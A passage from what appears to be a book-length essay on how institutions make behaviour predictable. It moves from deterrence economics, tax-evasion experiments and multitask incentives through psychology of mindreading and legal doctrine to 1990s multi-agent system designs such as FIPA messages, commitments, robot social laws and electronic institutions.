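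An outsider also can't predict the amount of a bid from the auction's rules alone. The seller can expect you to bid what the truck is worth to you, but needs to know that it's worth $800 to you to predict a bid of $800.

### When a punishment deters

Auctions and markets make some actions more profitable than others. Institutions can also use sanctions, which are costs imposed for breaking a rule. Becker gave the standard economic analysis in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and its simplest version needs only three quantities. Let g be what someone gains by breaking the rule, p the probability that they will be caught, and S the cost of the sanction to them. They keep g if nobody catches them and end up with g − S if somebody does. On average, breaking the rule is worth

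(1 − p)g + p(g − S) = g − pS.

Keeping the rule is worth zero, so a person who cares only about the average result will obey if pS is greater than g.

Suppose a train ticket costs $3, the penalty for travelling without one is $100, and inspectors check one journey in twenty. The expected penalty, pS, is $5, which is more than the $3 saved, so we would expect passengers to buy tickets. If the railway cuts staff so that inspectors check only one journey in fifty, pS falls to $2 and passengers gain on average by not paying. The railway could restore the incentive by raising the penalty above $150 or by checking more than 3% of journeys.

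Sometimes no amount of checking will deter an offender. Suppose a small haulage company could save $500,000 by dumping toxic waste, but owns only $100,000 worth of property. If the courts can't pursue the owners personally, the largest possible sanction is $100,000, and the company profits from dumping even if it is certain to be caught. Legal scholars call such an offender "judgment-proof".

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013 and concluded that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Real offenders therefore don't seem to behave as the formula implies. Taken literally, it implies that a tiny chance of an enormous penalty deters as well as a high chance of a moderate one, which would save money because penalties cost less than inspectors. People may also misjudge p. A passenger who has never seen an inspector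 may think it is zero.

The condition also rests on an unstated assumption that the person minds the sanction. S is the severity of the sanction as the offender sees it, which may differ from the amount printed on the ticket. A $100 fine matters little to a millionaire, and a protester who wants to be arrested may see arrest as a benefit. It is unclear what S would be for an AI agent that owns nothing and has no concern for its future.

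A sanction can make a rule less effective by changing how people see it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped it. A likely explanation is that guilt about keeping the staff waiting had deterred parents more than a fine of a few dollars did, and the fine removed that guilt by making lateness seem like a service they could buy. Someone who considered only the fine would have predicted fewer late arrivals, because they would have overlooked that people often follow norms without any formal sanction.

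### What Danish taxpayers hid

Most people in rich countries pay most of the tax they owe, which seems to conflict with the deterrence condition. Tax authorities audit few people and the fines are usually moderate, so pS seems far too low to deter anyone from evading. People may simply be honest, or the audit rate may be a poor measure of p.

Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) tried to separate these explanations in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, a field experiment with the Danish tax authority. They selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and randomly chose half for thorough audits. Taxpayers had already filed their returns, so the audits showed what people reported when they had no reason to expect special attention.

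Evasion depended mainly on who reported the income. Employers report wages to the tax authority and banks report interest, but other income, such as a self-employed plumber's earnings, appears only on the taxpayer's own return. Taxpayers had hidden well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but roughly 40% of the income they were supposed to report themselves. Because third parties report most income in Denmark, overall evasion was low.

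The deterrence condition predicts this. Suppose someone saves $400 by hiding $1,000 of income taxed at 40%, and anyone caught must pay the $400 plus an equal fine. Then S is $800, and hiding the income pays unless p is above one half. If the income is a wage, a computer can compare the return with the employer's report, so p is close to 1. If it is cash for repairing a neighbour's boiler, p may be only a few per cent.

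Comparing types of income isn't a perfect test, since people who choose self-employment may be more willing to cheat. A second part of the experiment deals with this better. The following year, the researchers sent some taxpayers letters warning of a possible or certain audit. The letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, little of which had gone undeclared. Because the recipients were chosen at random, differences in honesty can't explain the effect.

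Honesty may still matter, because taxpayers declared more than half of their self-reported income, often when they could probably have hidden it. An exaggerated fear of audits may also explain some of this. The true rate of evasion may be higher than the audits found, because even a thorough audit can miss cash payments.

An independent record made most of the difference in Denmark. The tax authority didn't need to know whether a particular employee was honest, because it had the employer's report. An employer and an employee could still agree to report a lower wage and share the tax they saved. In a later paper, Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez argue that this is hard to keep up in a large firm, where any one of many employees could reveal the true accounts. It is much easier in a firm with two employees, so the employer's report is a weaker check there.

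### Paying for the part that can be measured

Employers face a related problem when they can measure only some of the work they want done. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding the measurable part can make the rest worse.

Suppose a mechanic divides the day between x hours of repairs and y hours of checking that the repairs are safe. The owner pays a bonus of a for each hour of repairs and b for each hour of checking. If the mechanic finds both kinds of work equally tiring, the effort has a cost C that depends only on the total number of hours, and the mechanic will choose x and y to maximise

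ax + by − C(x + y).

Moving one hour from checking to repairs leaves the total unchanged and earns the mechanic a − b. The mechanic will therefore do both only if the two bonuses are equal. The owner can count repairs but can't see how carefully anyone checks them, so b has to be zero. Any bonus for repairs then gives the mechanic a reason to stop checking.

For example, suppose the mechanic on a fixed wage is content to work eight hours. As the owner asks, he or she spends six on repairs and two on checking. An hour of repairs is worth $50 to the owner, and each of those hours of checking prevents $150 worth of damage, so the day is worth $600. The owner then offers a bonus of $5 for each hour of repairs, and the mechanic now works ten hours and spends all of them on repairs. The day is worth $500, or $450 after the bonus, so the owner is $150 worse off.

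Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when the employer has a good measure of part of the job. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. They also suggest dividing the work differently. The garage could pay one mechanic per repair and another a fixed wage to do the checking, so that neither has to choose between the two tasks.

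The distortion will be smaller if the mechanic takes pride in careful work, or if checking one repair makes the next one easier. Holmström and Milgrom's own example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which might lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Such incentives can also lead people to falsify the measure itself. In *Rotten Apples*, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) looked for suspicious patterns of answers and sudden jumps in scores in Chicago's public schools. They estimated that teachers or administrators seriously cheated on the tests in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that cheating became more common when the rewards for high scores increased.

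Without meeting the mechanics, an outsider who knows how a garage pays them can predict which part of the job is likely to suffer. To predict how much it will suffer, the outsider also needs some idea of how much a particular mechanic cares about safety, which can't be inferred from the number of repairs completed each day.

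## When people turn to each other's minds

A garage owner deciding which mechanic to trust with the brakes has to think about what each one cares about, because the role of mechanic doesn't determine that. People also turn from roles to minds when someone breaks a rule, when a situation is too new for any script to cover, and when a wrong guess could lead to a large loss. These conditions often occur together. For example, a customer whose mechanic drives off towards the motorway in the customer's car faces a broken rule, an unfamiliar situation and a large possible loss.

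The most familiar trigger for thinking about someone's mind is a broken rule. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, describe blame as a process that starts when an observer notices that someone has violated a norm. The observer considers the person's reasons only after deciding that the act was intentional. People also look for causes more after bad events than after good ones, according to a review by Bruckmüller, Hegarty and colleagues (2017), *When do past events require explanation?* There is less direct evidence about puzzling behaviour than one might expect. Korman and Malle (2016), in *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?*, point out that research on how people explain actions by mental states had concentrated on ordinary actions, where people can already fill in the mental states from familiar scripts.

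### What a broken rule reveals

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, use the example of an academic gown to explain why breaking a norm reveals more about a person's mind than following it. People don't conclude that a speaker who wears a gown at a graduation ceremony likes gowns, but someone who wears one to a café probably has a personal reason, such as wanting to look scholarly or having mistaken the date of the ceremony. A norm gives everyone a reason to comply, so compliance needs no further explanation. Someone who breaks the norm must have had another reason strong enough to outweigh the reason to comply.

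Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that one person in a hundred loves wearing academic gowns. At the ceremony every speaker wears one, so seeing the gown leaves the probability at 1%. Now suppose that gown-lovers wear a gown on one café visit in a hundred, and everyone else on one visit in a hundred thousand. The probability that a customer in a gown loves gowns is

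(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.91.

Uttich and Lombrozo applied the idea to a puzzle that the philosopher Joshua Knobe discovered. In Knobe's story, a company chairman approves a plan that will raise profits and, as a side effect, harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment. Most people (82%) said that he harmed it intentionally. When the side effect helped the environment instead, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally, although he was just as indifferent. Some researchers concluded that moral disapproval biases people's judgements about minds, or is even part of how people make those judgements. Uttich and Lombrozo offered the simpler explanation that the chairman, by breaking a norm against harming the environment, showed that he valued it less than profit, whereas helping it as a side effect showed nothing about how he ranked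 the two.

To test this, Uttich and Lombrozo kept the harm the same and changed the norm. In one of the stories they gave to 300 students, the plan had a 25% chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurred. The industry's standard allowed a risk of up to 5% in one version and up to 45% in the other. Across all the stories, students thought it more appropriate to call the side effect intentional when the plan broke the standard, even if the norm was only a convention about a product's colour. The effect was modest. The chairman's story on its own showed a reliable difference only when they repeated it with 431 people, whose ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 4.96 when he broke the standard and 4.42 when he kept to it.

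A second experiment, with 96 students, reversed the norms. A supervillain's henchman, whose job was to do as much evil as possible, robbed a bank by a method that would also either improve or damage the health of the town. Students rated the helpful side effect, which broke the villains' norms, as slightly more intentional than the harmful one. In matching stories about superheroes, they rated the harmful side effect as more intentional.

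The third experiment is the most relevant to prediction. Uttich and Lombrozo asked 156 students what the chairman, and a doctor in a similar story, would do the following month. Answers from students who knew nothing about the pair's past behaviour served as a baseline. Learning that the chairman had broken a norm moved predictions further from the baseline than learning that he had followed one. For the doctor, the difference was small and uncertain. In the second experiment, students' predictions about heroes had fitted the theory, but their predictions about villains had not. The evidence therefore supports the theory better as an account of how people interpret an act than as an account of what they expect next.

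Earlier research on roles had suggested the same thing. In 1961 Edward Jones, Keith Davis and Kenneth Gergen found that observers learned little about job applicants who claimed to have exactly the personality the job required, and much more about those who claimed the opposite. *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior* calls this a classic finding, but argues that a later attempt to extend it confused the effect of playing a role badly with the effect of the occupation itself. By contrast, Colomy and Rhoades found in *Role Performance and Person Perception* that behaviour that fit a role was about as informative as behaviour that departed from it.

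These results need not conflict, because under Bayes' rule, compliance is uninformative only when nearly everyone complies. Uttich and Lombrozo give the example of organ donation, which most Americans approve of but many don't sign up for. Signing up might reveal more about a person than failing to. A mechanic who refuses to pass an unsafe car while the owner is shouting is following a rule, but a customer who sees this learns a good deal about the mechanic.

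### Separating the job from the person

People who never break the rules of their role still make choices, and observers can learn from those too. *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents* (Baker, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a newcomer to a house-building charity who wants a dedicated volunteer as a mentor. One volunteer splits their time between hammering nails and scrolling on a phone, and another between hammering and painting. The newcomer has to work out how much of this behaviour comes from commitment to the work and how much from personal taste.

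The experiments replaced the volunteers with Teal, a freelance worker. Each hour Teal chose between two tasks from a set of four. Two of them, including working at a microscope, paid a fixed amount, and the others, including painting, paid nothing. After seeing four choices, people rated how much Teal cared about the job and how much Teal liked each task.

One way to do this is to assume that the value of a task to Teal is

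personal liking + value of doing the job,

where the second part counts only for paid tasks. If Teal chooses the microscope over painting, either part could explain the choice. If Teal chooses painting, the job can't explain it, so Teal probably likes painting more by a margin bigger than the value of doing the job. An ideal observer would consider every combination of likings and commitment and ask how well each one fits all four choices. Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with this calculation and with two shortcuts. One shortcut simply counts how often Teal chose a task. The other divides that count by the number of times the task was available.

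| Method | Correlation with people's ratings, first experiment | Correlation when the methods disagreed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Choices divided by opportunities | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Simple count | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Each experiment had 50 participants. The second used sets of choices for which the methods gave different answers, and simple counting predicted participants' ratings far better than the other methods did. But counting treats paid and unpaid tasks alike. When Teal had chosen a paid and an unpaid task equally often, participants tended to think that Teal liked the paid one less, as the full calculation also implies.

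People therefore seem to keep a rough tally of someone's choices and correct it for what the job requires. Doing so takes little effort, which weakens the argument that people must predict others mainly from their roles because reading minds is too laborious. Participants also learned that Teal had both likes and a job, and then answered questions about each, so the experiment doesn't show how often people distinguish the two unprompted.

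### When the effort seems worthwhile

Westra's *Character and theory of mind* describes an experiment by Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske (2013) in which participants expected to work with two consultants and read statements about them in a brain scanner. Some participants believed that their chance of a $50 prize depended on the joint work, and others that it depended only on a task they did alone. In the first group, a brain region that is active when people think about character responded more to statements that conflicted with what they already knew about the consultants, while in the second group it responded more to statements that agreed. Westra interprets this to mean that people revise their picture of someone when they will have to deal with that person, and otherwise dismiss surprises as noise. Brain activity is indirect evidence for this interpretation, but the interpretation would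 explain why a customer might shrug at an odd remark from a cashier and worry about the same remark from a surgeon.

Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of research on moral judgement. They argue that people consider a wrongdoer's intentions when they expect the benefits to outweigh the effort and social risk. For example, people who are busy with another task judge accidental harm more harshly than people who can concentrate, although they can still tell that it was an accident. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that understanding individuals is more useful where people can choose whom to deal with than where kinship and obligation fix most relationships. In a comparison of ten societies, communities in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to intentions than eight small-scale societies did, though in all ten the weight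 also varied with the situation.

### The case for mindreading

The philosopher Shannon Spaulding doubts that people can use roles and mindreading separately, as the idea of switching from one to the other implies. According to Andrews and colleagues' summary of Spaulding's *How We Understand Others* (2018), stereotypes, social categories and the situation shape the information that people use to read minds. People also don't always aim for accuracy, and may want a quick answer or one that confirms what they already think. They often assume that members of their own group think as they do, and rely on stereotypes for outsiders.

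In a 1980 study by Andrew Sagar and Janet Schofield, which Westra describes, a racial stereotype affected what children thought another pupil intended. Children of about twelve saw ambiguous incidents, such as one pupil bumping into another in a corridor or taking a pencil without asking. They judged the same act to be meaner and more threatening when the pupil who did it was black. *Phenomenology of Social Explanation* argues more broadly that many of the practices critics offer as alternatives to mindreading involve explaining behaviour.

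Westra combines traits and mental states in a single hierarchy. Character traits, which last for years, are at the top, followed by beliefs and desires, and then by intentions to make particular movements. Each level makes some possibilities at the next level more likely. Suppose you think Tom is dishonest, and a woman drops her wallet in front of him. You expect him to want the wallet, and therefore to check whether anyone is watching, pick it up and pocket it. If the woman turns round, you expect him to hand it over as if he had always meant to. If he does something unexpected, you can change your mind about what he wanted or about his character, or put it down to chance.

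An honest Tom might make the same movements, looking around for the owner and pocketing the wallet to take it to the police. Westra argues that the trait therefore doesn't predict the movements by itself, and that people must also consider Tom's beliefs and desires. People also need to consider someone's beliefs and desires to decide when a trait is relevant. If our rule is that generous people leave large tips in restaurants, we'll expect a large tip even after terrible service, or when a friend is paying. A narrower rule, such as one about well-lit sushi restaurants, won't help us anywhere else. Westra's solution is to ask which features of a situation the person thinks are relevant to their goals.

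Supporters of pluralistic folk psychology, who see mindreading as one method among many, have several replies. Andrews (2008), in *It's in your nature*, argues that attributing a trait isn't shorthand for attributing beliefs and desires, because we can predict people from traits they would deny having, and such traits can't be their own reasons for acting. For example, a man who thinks of himself as careful with money may be predictably stingy. Fiebich (2019), in *In defense of pluralist theory*, rejects the assumption that people have a default way of understanding one another.

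Pluralists can also answer the restaurant problem. Anyone familiar with restaurants knows that the service affects the tip and the lighting usually doesn't. Someone who knows nothing else about a diner could only assume that the diner knows this too, and that assumption wouldn't improve the prediction. Some evidence also counts against the idea that people begin with traits. Bertram Malle and Jess Holbrook (2012) found that people who watched or read about behaviour usually inferred intentions and desires faster than personality. Westra points to experiments in which people judged character from a face within a tenth of a second, but such first impressions may have little influence on what people infer from behaviour.

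The pluralists' answer is convincing for restaurants and other familiar settings, but Westra's account is better for unfamiliar ones. Most people have no script for a dishonest man whose victim suddenly turns round, but they can work out what he will do from what he wants and what he now knows. Spaulding is probably right that people seldom use a role or a stereotype without any ideas about minds, though the role itself can supply those ideas, as it does with the garage mechanic.

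### How courts divide the work

Courts also have to decide when to inquire into a person's mind, and they do so differently for contracts and crimes. In 1952 A. H. Zehmer, who ran a restaurant in Virginia, wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife would sell their farm to W. O. Lucy for $50,000, and both Zehmers signed it. Zehmer later said he had been drinking and had meant it as a joke, to make Lucy admit he didn't have the money. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court enforced the sale. The men had discussed the terms at length, and Zehmer had rewritten the note so that his wife could sign too. A reasonable person would have taken this conduct as agreement, so Zehmer's private intention didn't matter.

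The court did consider Lucy's mind to some extent, noting that he believed the offer was serious. If he had known that Zehmer was joking, there would have been no contract. But the rule protects anyone who takes a signed promise at face value, so strangers can trade without investigating each other's sincerity. Kupfer and colleagues note that people who break a contract are also generally liable whether or not they meant to break it.

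For most serious crimes, the prosecution must prove a guilty mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Kupfer and colleagues explain that punishment is usually heaviest for intentional wrongdoing, lighter for recklessness and lighter again for negligence, while accidents usually go unpunished. In the American case *Morissette v. United States* (1952), Joseph Morissette had taken about three tons of bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider this, and the jury convicted him of stealing government property. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury should have decided what he believed. Jurors could not observe his belief directly, but they could infer it from evidence such as his taking the casings openly, in daylight, from heaps that had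 lain rusting for years.

Courts don't always consider a person's state of mind. In negligence cases, they ask what a reasonable person would have done, so a learner driver may have to meet the standard of a qualified one. Under strict liability, a person can be guilty without any culpable intention, as with many traffic offences. Kupfer and colleagues find no single principle behind these exceptions, but they find that a guilty mind is more often necessary when the accused faces prison or lasting disgrace, and less often when intentions are hard to prove or the activity is very dangerous, such as keeping tigers. High stakes can make courts more or less likely to consider a person's state of mind, depending on whether the accused or the public has more to lose.

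### Posts where punishment comes too late

Some jobs let people do harm that no later punishment could deter or repair. An airline pilot who intends to die in a crash has no reason to fear prison, and a treasurer who can steal enough to disappear may take the risk. The deterrence condition fails in such cases because the sanction comes too late or is too small. Institutions respond partly by being more careful about who gets the job.

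Vetting means investigating candidates before appointing them, for example by checking their criminal records, debts and references, and sometimes by interviewing people who know them. It considers the individual in a system that otherwise treats people in the same role as interchangeable. Most of the evidence is still a record of behaviour, and Uttich and Lombrozo's argument may explain why such evidence is better for excluding people than for approving them. One past theft reveals much more about a candidate for treasurer than ten years of honesty in jobs with nothing worth stealing, because nearly anyone would have been honest in those jobs.

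After the appointment, the law may impose fiduciary duties, which require someone with power over another person's affairs to act loyally in that person's interests. Trustees, lawyers and company directors have these duties because their work needs too much judgement for a list of rules to cover. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court found no fraud, but still made him give the lease and its profits to the child. It didn't have to decide whether he had really tried to renew the lease for the child. If trustees must hand over whatever they gain from their position, they have less reason to put their own interests first, whatever their character.

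A court can enforce this only after someone discovers the gain, so fiduciary duties alone wouldn't stop the treasurer from disappearing. They give more protection when they require people to reveal conflicts of interest and get consent before acting. Organisations with a lot to lose often add other precautions, such as requiring two signatures for large payments.

### What human predictability takes for granted

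All these methods depend on conditions that people rarely notice because nearly everyone they meet satisfies them. An AI agent might not satisfy them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed some of these conditions in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he asked what facts about human beings make rules against violence and theft necessary and workable.

People have similar bodies and needs, so an observer can assume that a stranger wants food and sleep and tries to avoid pain. This is why the prediction about the peasants' crop required no knowledge of the individual families. Similar bodies also help people guess one another's mistakes, since everyone knows what it is like to be tired or distracted. Human bodies also limit what anyone can do. A dishonest mechanic can damage only so many cars in a day and can't work in two garages at once.

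People learn norms in childhood that give them a shared sense of what is normal and what stands out. Uttich and Lombrozo cite studies in which children under four predicted that a person would follow a norm even if that person did not know it or wanted to do something else. Older children and adults are more likely to expect people to act on their preferences. By the time people take a job, they have had years of practice in queuing, keeping promises and accepting correction, so an employer only has to teach them the rules of the role.

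A lasting identity connects what a person does today with what happens to them later. It lets people build up reputations and debts, and it lets a lesson from one mistake affect the next decision. Con artists change their names and move between towns to break this connection.

People can also be punished by losing money, freedom or the company of others, and they usually care about these losses in advance. Hart observed that there would be much less reason for rules against violence if people were as hard to injure as animals with thick shells. Rules alone are less useful for predicting what someone with nothing left to lose will do.

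Finally, people are roughly comparable in power. Some are much stronger or cleverer than others, but Hart pointed out that even the strongest have to sleep, and a few ordinary people together can usually overcome one exceptional person. Nearly everyone therefore has a reason to accept rules that restrain everyone, and others can count on that reason without knowing the person. The assumption is weakest for rulers with loyal armies, so their subjects may have to study a ruler's moods even when they know the law well.

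## Public rules for software agents before language models

Software lacks most of what makes people predictable to one another. Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1990s, when they began planning for "open" systems in which programs written by different companies, which they called agents, would trade, negotiate and share work. For example, a garage's ordering agent might buy brake pads from a supplier's sales agent without either company seeing the other's code.

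### A message defined by belief

The agents needed a common language, and its designers borrowed from the philosophy of speech acts, which treats promising, ordering and informing as kinds of action. The best-known standard came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a nonprofit association of companies and universities, which published an early version in 1997. The later standard, FIPA (2002), lists 22 types of message, such as "request", "propose" and "agree", and defines them by the sender's beliefs and intentions.

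Suppose the supplier's agent, i, sends the garage's agent, j, an "inform" message that forty brake pads are in stock. Call this statement φ. Under the standard, i may send the message only if

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ).

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j already has a belief about whether φ is true, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being certain. So the supplier's agent must believe that the pads are in stock, must not think that the garage's agent already has a view on whether they are, and must intend the garage's agent to come to believe that they are.

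Suppose the shelves are empty. If the supplier's stock list was out of date, its agent believed the statement and complied with the standard. If the list showed no pads and the agent sent the message to win the order, it broke the standard. The garage's log contains the same message in both cases.

Reading the supplier's code might not settle the question. A few programs keep a list labelled "beliefs", but most don't, and two programs with identical lists can act differently. Without an agreed test, any programmer could declare that a program believes whatever it sends. The garage could take the intentional stance and credit the supplier's agent with beliefs that fit its behaviour. This is a poor basis for deciding who broke a rule, because two interpretations can fit equally well, as they did with Dennett's Ella.

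The definition also excludes some ordinary messages. Two agents that have agreed on $12 a pad may want to close the deal by restating the price, but neither may "inform" the other of something they both already know. FIPA conceded in a footnote that an agent might have reasons not to be sincere, such as protecting confidential information, and left these cases outside the standard. The approach came from a France Télécom language for programs that talk to their own users, where sincerity is a reasonable assumption, though it is much less reasonable between a buyer and a seller.

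### What an independent observer can verify

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge turned the complaint into a precise requirement. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998), he called the meaning of a message verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), he added that FIPA's definitions fail this test because nobody knew how to attribute such beliefs and intentions to programs.

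Wooldridge's own solution was to replace belief with a definition of knowledge that applies to any program. A program knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the program is in its current state. Suppose the supplier's program stores the number 40, and the warehouse is built so that no pad can leave without the number changing. Then there are 40 pads in every state where the program stores 40, so it knows that there are 40. If staff can take a pad without recording it, the program could store 40 when only 39 pads are left, so it doesn't know how many there are, even when the number is right.

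An observer can prove such things mathematically, but only with the program and a model of the system around it. A supplier is unlikely to grant every customer this form of inner transparency. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept, not a serious rival to the existing standards.

### The life of a commitment

In 1998 Munindar Singh, also a computer scientist, proposed defining messages by what they publicly commit the sender to. Singh (1999) argued that definitions based on beliefs and intentions don't suit most applications, because nobody can determine these uniformly across agents of different designs. People already disregard private intentions in some settings. A bidder at an auction owes the price whatever he or she intended, and the court in *Lucy v. Zehmer* treated the sale of the farm the same way.

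In a commitment, a debtor owes something to a creditor, often only if a condition is met. Anyone who can see the messages and the delivery can track what the supplier owes the garage.

| Event | What happens to the commitment |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00: the supplier's agent offers forty pads for $480, delivered by Friday, if the garage accepts by noon | Created, with a condition |
| Monday, 11:15: the garage's agent accepts | The condition now holds, so the supplier owes the pads |
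| *Either* the pads arrive on Thursday | Discharged |
| *or* the supplier's agent withdraws on Wednesday | Cancelled |
| *or* Friday ends with no pads and no withdrawal | Violated |

If debtors could cancel their commitments freely, creditors would have little reason to rely on them, so cancelling needs its own rules. For example, the marketplace might require anyone who withdraws after an acceptance to pay $50. The supplier's withdrawal on Wednesday would then create a new commitment to pay the garage $50, which the supplier could discharge or violate.

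Commitments can also come with a role. An agent that joins the marketplace as a seller might have to answer every price request and quote all buyers the same price on a given day. A buyer's agent can then expect this of a seller it has never dealt with, much as the customer at the garage knows what to expect of an unfamiliar mechanic.

Designers could keep the form of FIPA's messages while changing their meaning. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) defined message types by their effects on commitments, using a syntax compatible with FIPA's. An "inform" message might commit the sender to the truth of the statement. The supplier with empty shelves would then have violated a commitment, whether its agent lied or used an old list.

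That makes the dispute much easier to settle, but it ignores the difference between a mistake and a lie, which matters for prediction. A supplier with a bad stock list can correct it, while one whose agent lies to win orders will probably do it again. A commitment also specifies what an agent must do, but others can rely on it only if the agent has some reason to comply or no way to avoid complying.

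### Traffic laws for robots

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) proposed that programmers build a shared set of restrictions, which they called a social law, into their robots in advance. They had in mind a planned Stanford building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, for example, the robots can avoid head-on collisions without knowing where the others are going. A single programmer could instead plan all their movements, but would have to revise the plan whenever someone added a robot. The robots could also negotiate whenever two of them were about to collide, but they might then do little besides negotiate.

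They studied how much such laws slow down robots moving between the squares of an n × n grid. The simplest law requires every robot to move constantly along one winding route that passes through every square and returns to the start. The robots never collide, even if they can't see. But on a 100 × 100 grid the route has 10,000 squares, so a robot that needs to reach the square just behind it must travel 9,999 steps.

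Robots that can see the neighbouring squares can use a better law. One-way roads in alternating directions cover the grid, and the first robot to reach a junction has priority. Further rules tell robots how to leave the roads and when to wait. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that no collisions occur, and that a robot can complete a trip that would take t units of time on an empty grid in about t + 2n. A trip of length n therefore takes about three times as long as on an empty grid. The result holds for large grids with relatively few robots. Each robot still chooses where to go and in what order, and nobody else needs to know its plans.

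A stricter law makes the other robots more predictable but leaves each robot fewer ways to reach its own goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could find a law that balances the two, given the agents' abilities and possible goals. They showed that this problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But designers have to solve it only once for each system, and they can sometimes see that a law such as keeping right will work.

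The guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the laws. Programmers can safely be assumed to obey the rule to keep right, but a robot whose programmer left out the waiting rules might arrive sooner, as long as the other robots followed them. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that some laws may be irrational to follow when agents have different designers, and that the theory had neglected this. In the terms used for people, social laws such as keeping right are conventions, while laws such as the waiting rules are more like social norms.

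### An institution made of software

A group at Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, near Barcelona, assumed instead that agents might be selfish, badly written or fraudulent. To deal with such agents, the group used "electronic institutions", sets of roles and rules that software enforces. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presented a program that could run any institution described in the right format.

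The description divides the institution's activity into scenes, in which agents with particular roles exchange messages in a fixed order. A scene is a kind of script that the agents can't depart from. The description specifies who may enter each scene, what each role may say at each point, and where an agent may go next. In an example based on a double auction, traders first enter a meeting room, where a manager matches them by the goods they want to trade. When there are enough traders, the manager opens a trading room, and each trader who enters it becomes a buyer or a seller.

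AMELI assigns every outside agent a program called a governor, and the agent can communicate only with its governor. When a buyer's agent bids, its governor passes the bid to the program managing the scene, which checks it against the rules and what has happened so far. If the bid is valid, the manager forwards it and updates the state of the auction. If not, the manager doesn't forward it, and the governor notifies the buyer's agent that the bid failed. In a sample run, AMELI rejected a bid for zero units at €18. Governors also track obligations. They add an obligation to pay when a buyer accepts an offer and remove it when the buyer pays.

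An outside agent only had to open a communication channel, so its programmer could use any language and design. The agents and governors exchanged messages in FIPA's format, but AMELI checked them only against the rules of the scene, not against any agent's beliefs.

The checks keep the auction orderly but can't stop a buyer's agent from bidding more than the item is worth to it. The trading room in the sample run had five participants, including the manager. The run showed that the software worked but didn't test it against many determined cheats.

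### Blocking an action or punishing it

*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2006) distinguishes two ways to uphold a rule. Regimentation makes violations impossible, while enforcement detects violations and reacts to them. A chess program regiments the rules of chess if it doesn't let players move a rook diagonally. In a tournament hall, a player can make that move, so enforcement depends on a referee noticing it and ordering the player to take it back. The paper classes AMELI's governors as regimentation because they let only permitted actions through.

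Enforcement requires extra rules about who checks for violations and what happens when they find one, and people can break these too. A referee may miss an illegal move, so a tournament may need a committee to annul badly refereed games, and perhaps someone to watch the committee. Human institutions end this chain of oversight at some final authority, such as a supreme court. Grossi and colleagues thought that electronic institutions needed only one level of enforcement, because their designers would program the referees and could trust them. They added that this might change if institutions began hiring outside agents as enforcers.

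Regimentation can be inconvenient. A postal service could prevent disputes over damaged parcels by making couriers wait while each customer opens the box, but deliveries would take far longer. Regimentation also removes a source of information, because agents can earn a reputation for keeping a rule only if they are able to break it.

Grossi and colleagues assume that an institution has no access to agents' inner workings, but conclude that designing an effective sanction requires assumptions about them. Even probation works on people as a warning, but agents from different developers may not share this reaction. A simple program cannot recognize that it is being punished, although a ban that stops it from completing its task gives its developer a reason to fix it. A more sophisticated agent may treat a fine as one more cost and pay it whenever breaking the rule is worth more, as parents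 did at the Israeli day-care centres.

In *From the Theory of Mind to the Construction of Social Reality*, Boella and van der Torre explain institutions through mindreading, by treating an institution as if it were an agent with beliefs and goals. On their account, an agent is obliged to do something only if, among other conditions, it wants to avoid the sanction. Regimentation needs no such condition, since a governor blocks a forbidden bid whatever the bidder wants.

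### Actions outside the institution

A governor can block a forbidden bid because every bid must pass through it. But if two buyers' agents have a private channel, they can agree to keep their bids low, and every message that reaches their governors will be legal. The institution also depends on reports of physical events. For example, someone has to record whether the brake pads arrived and whether they fit.

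Blocking is also less useful when a rule requires an action. If a buyer never pays, there is no message to block. An institution can often avoid this problem by changing the order of events, as online shops do when they take payment before sending the goods. Otherwise it needs a sanction, and a ban will have little effect on an agent that can return under another name.

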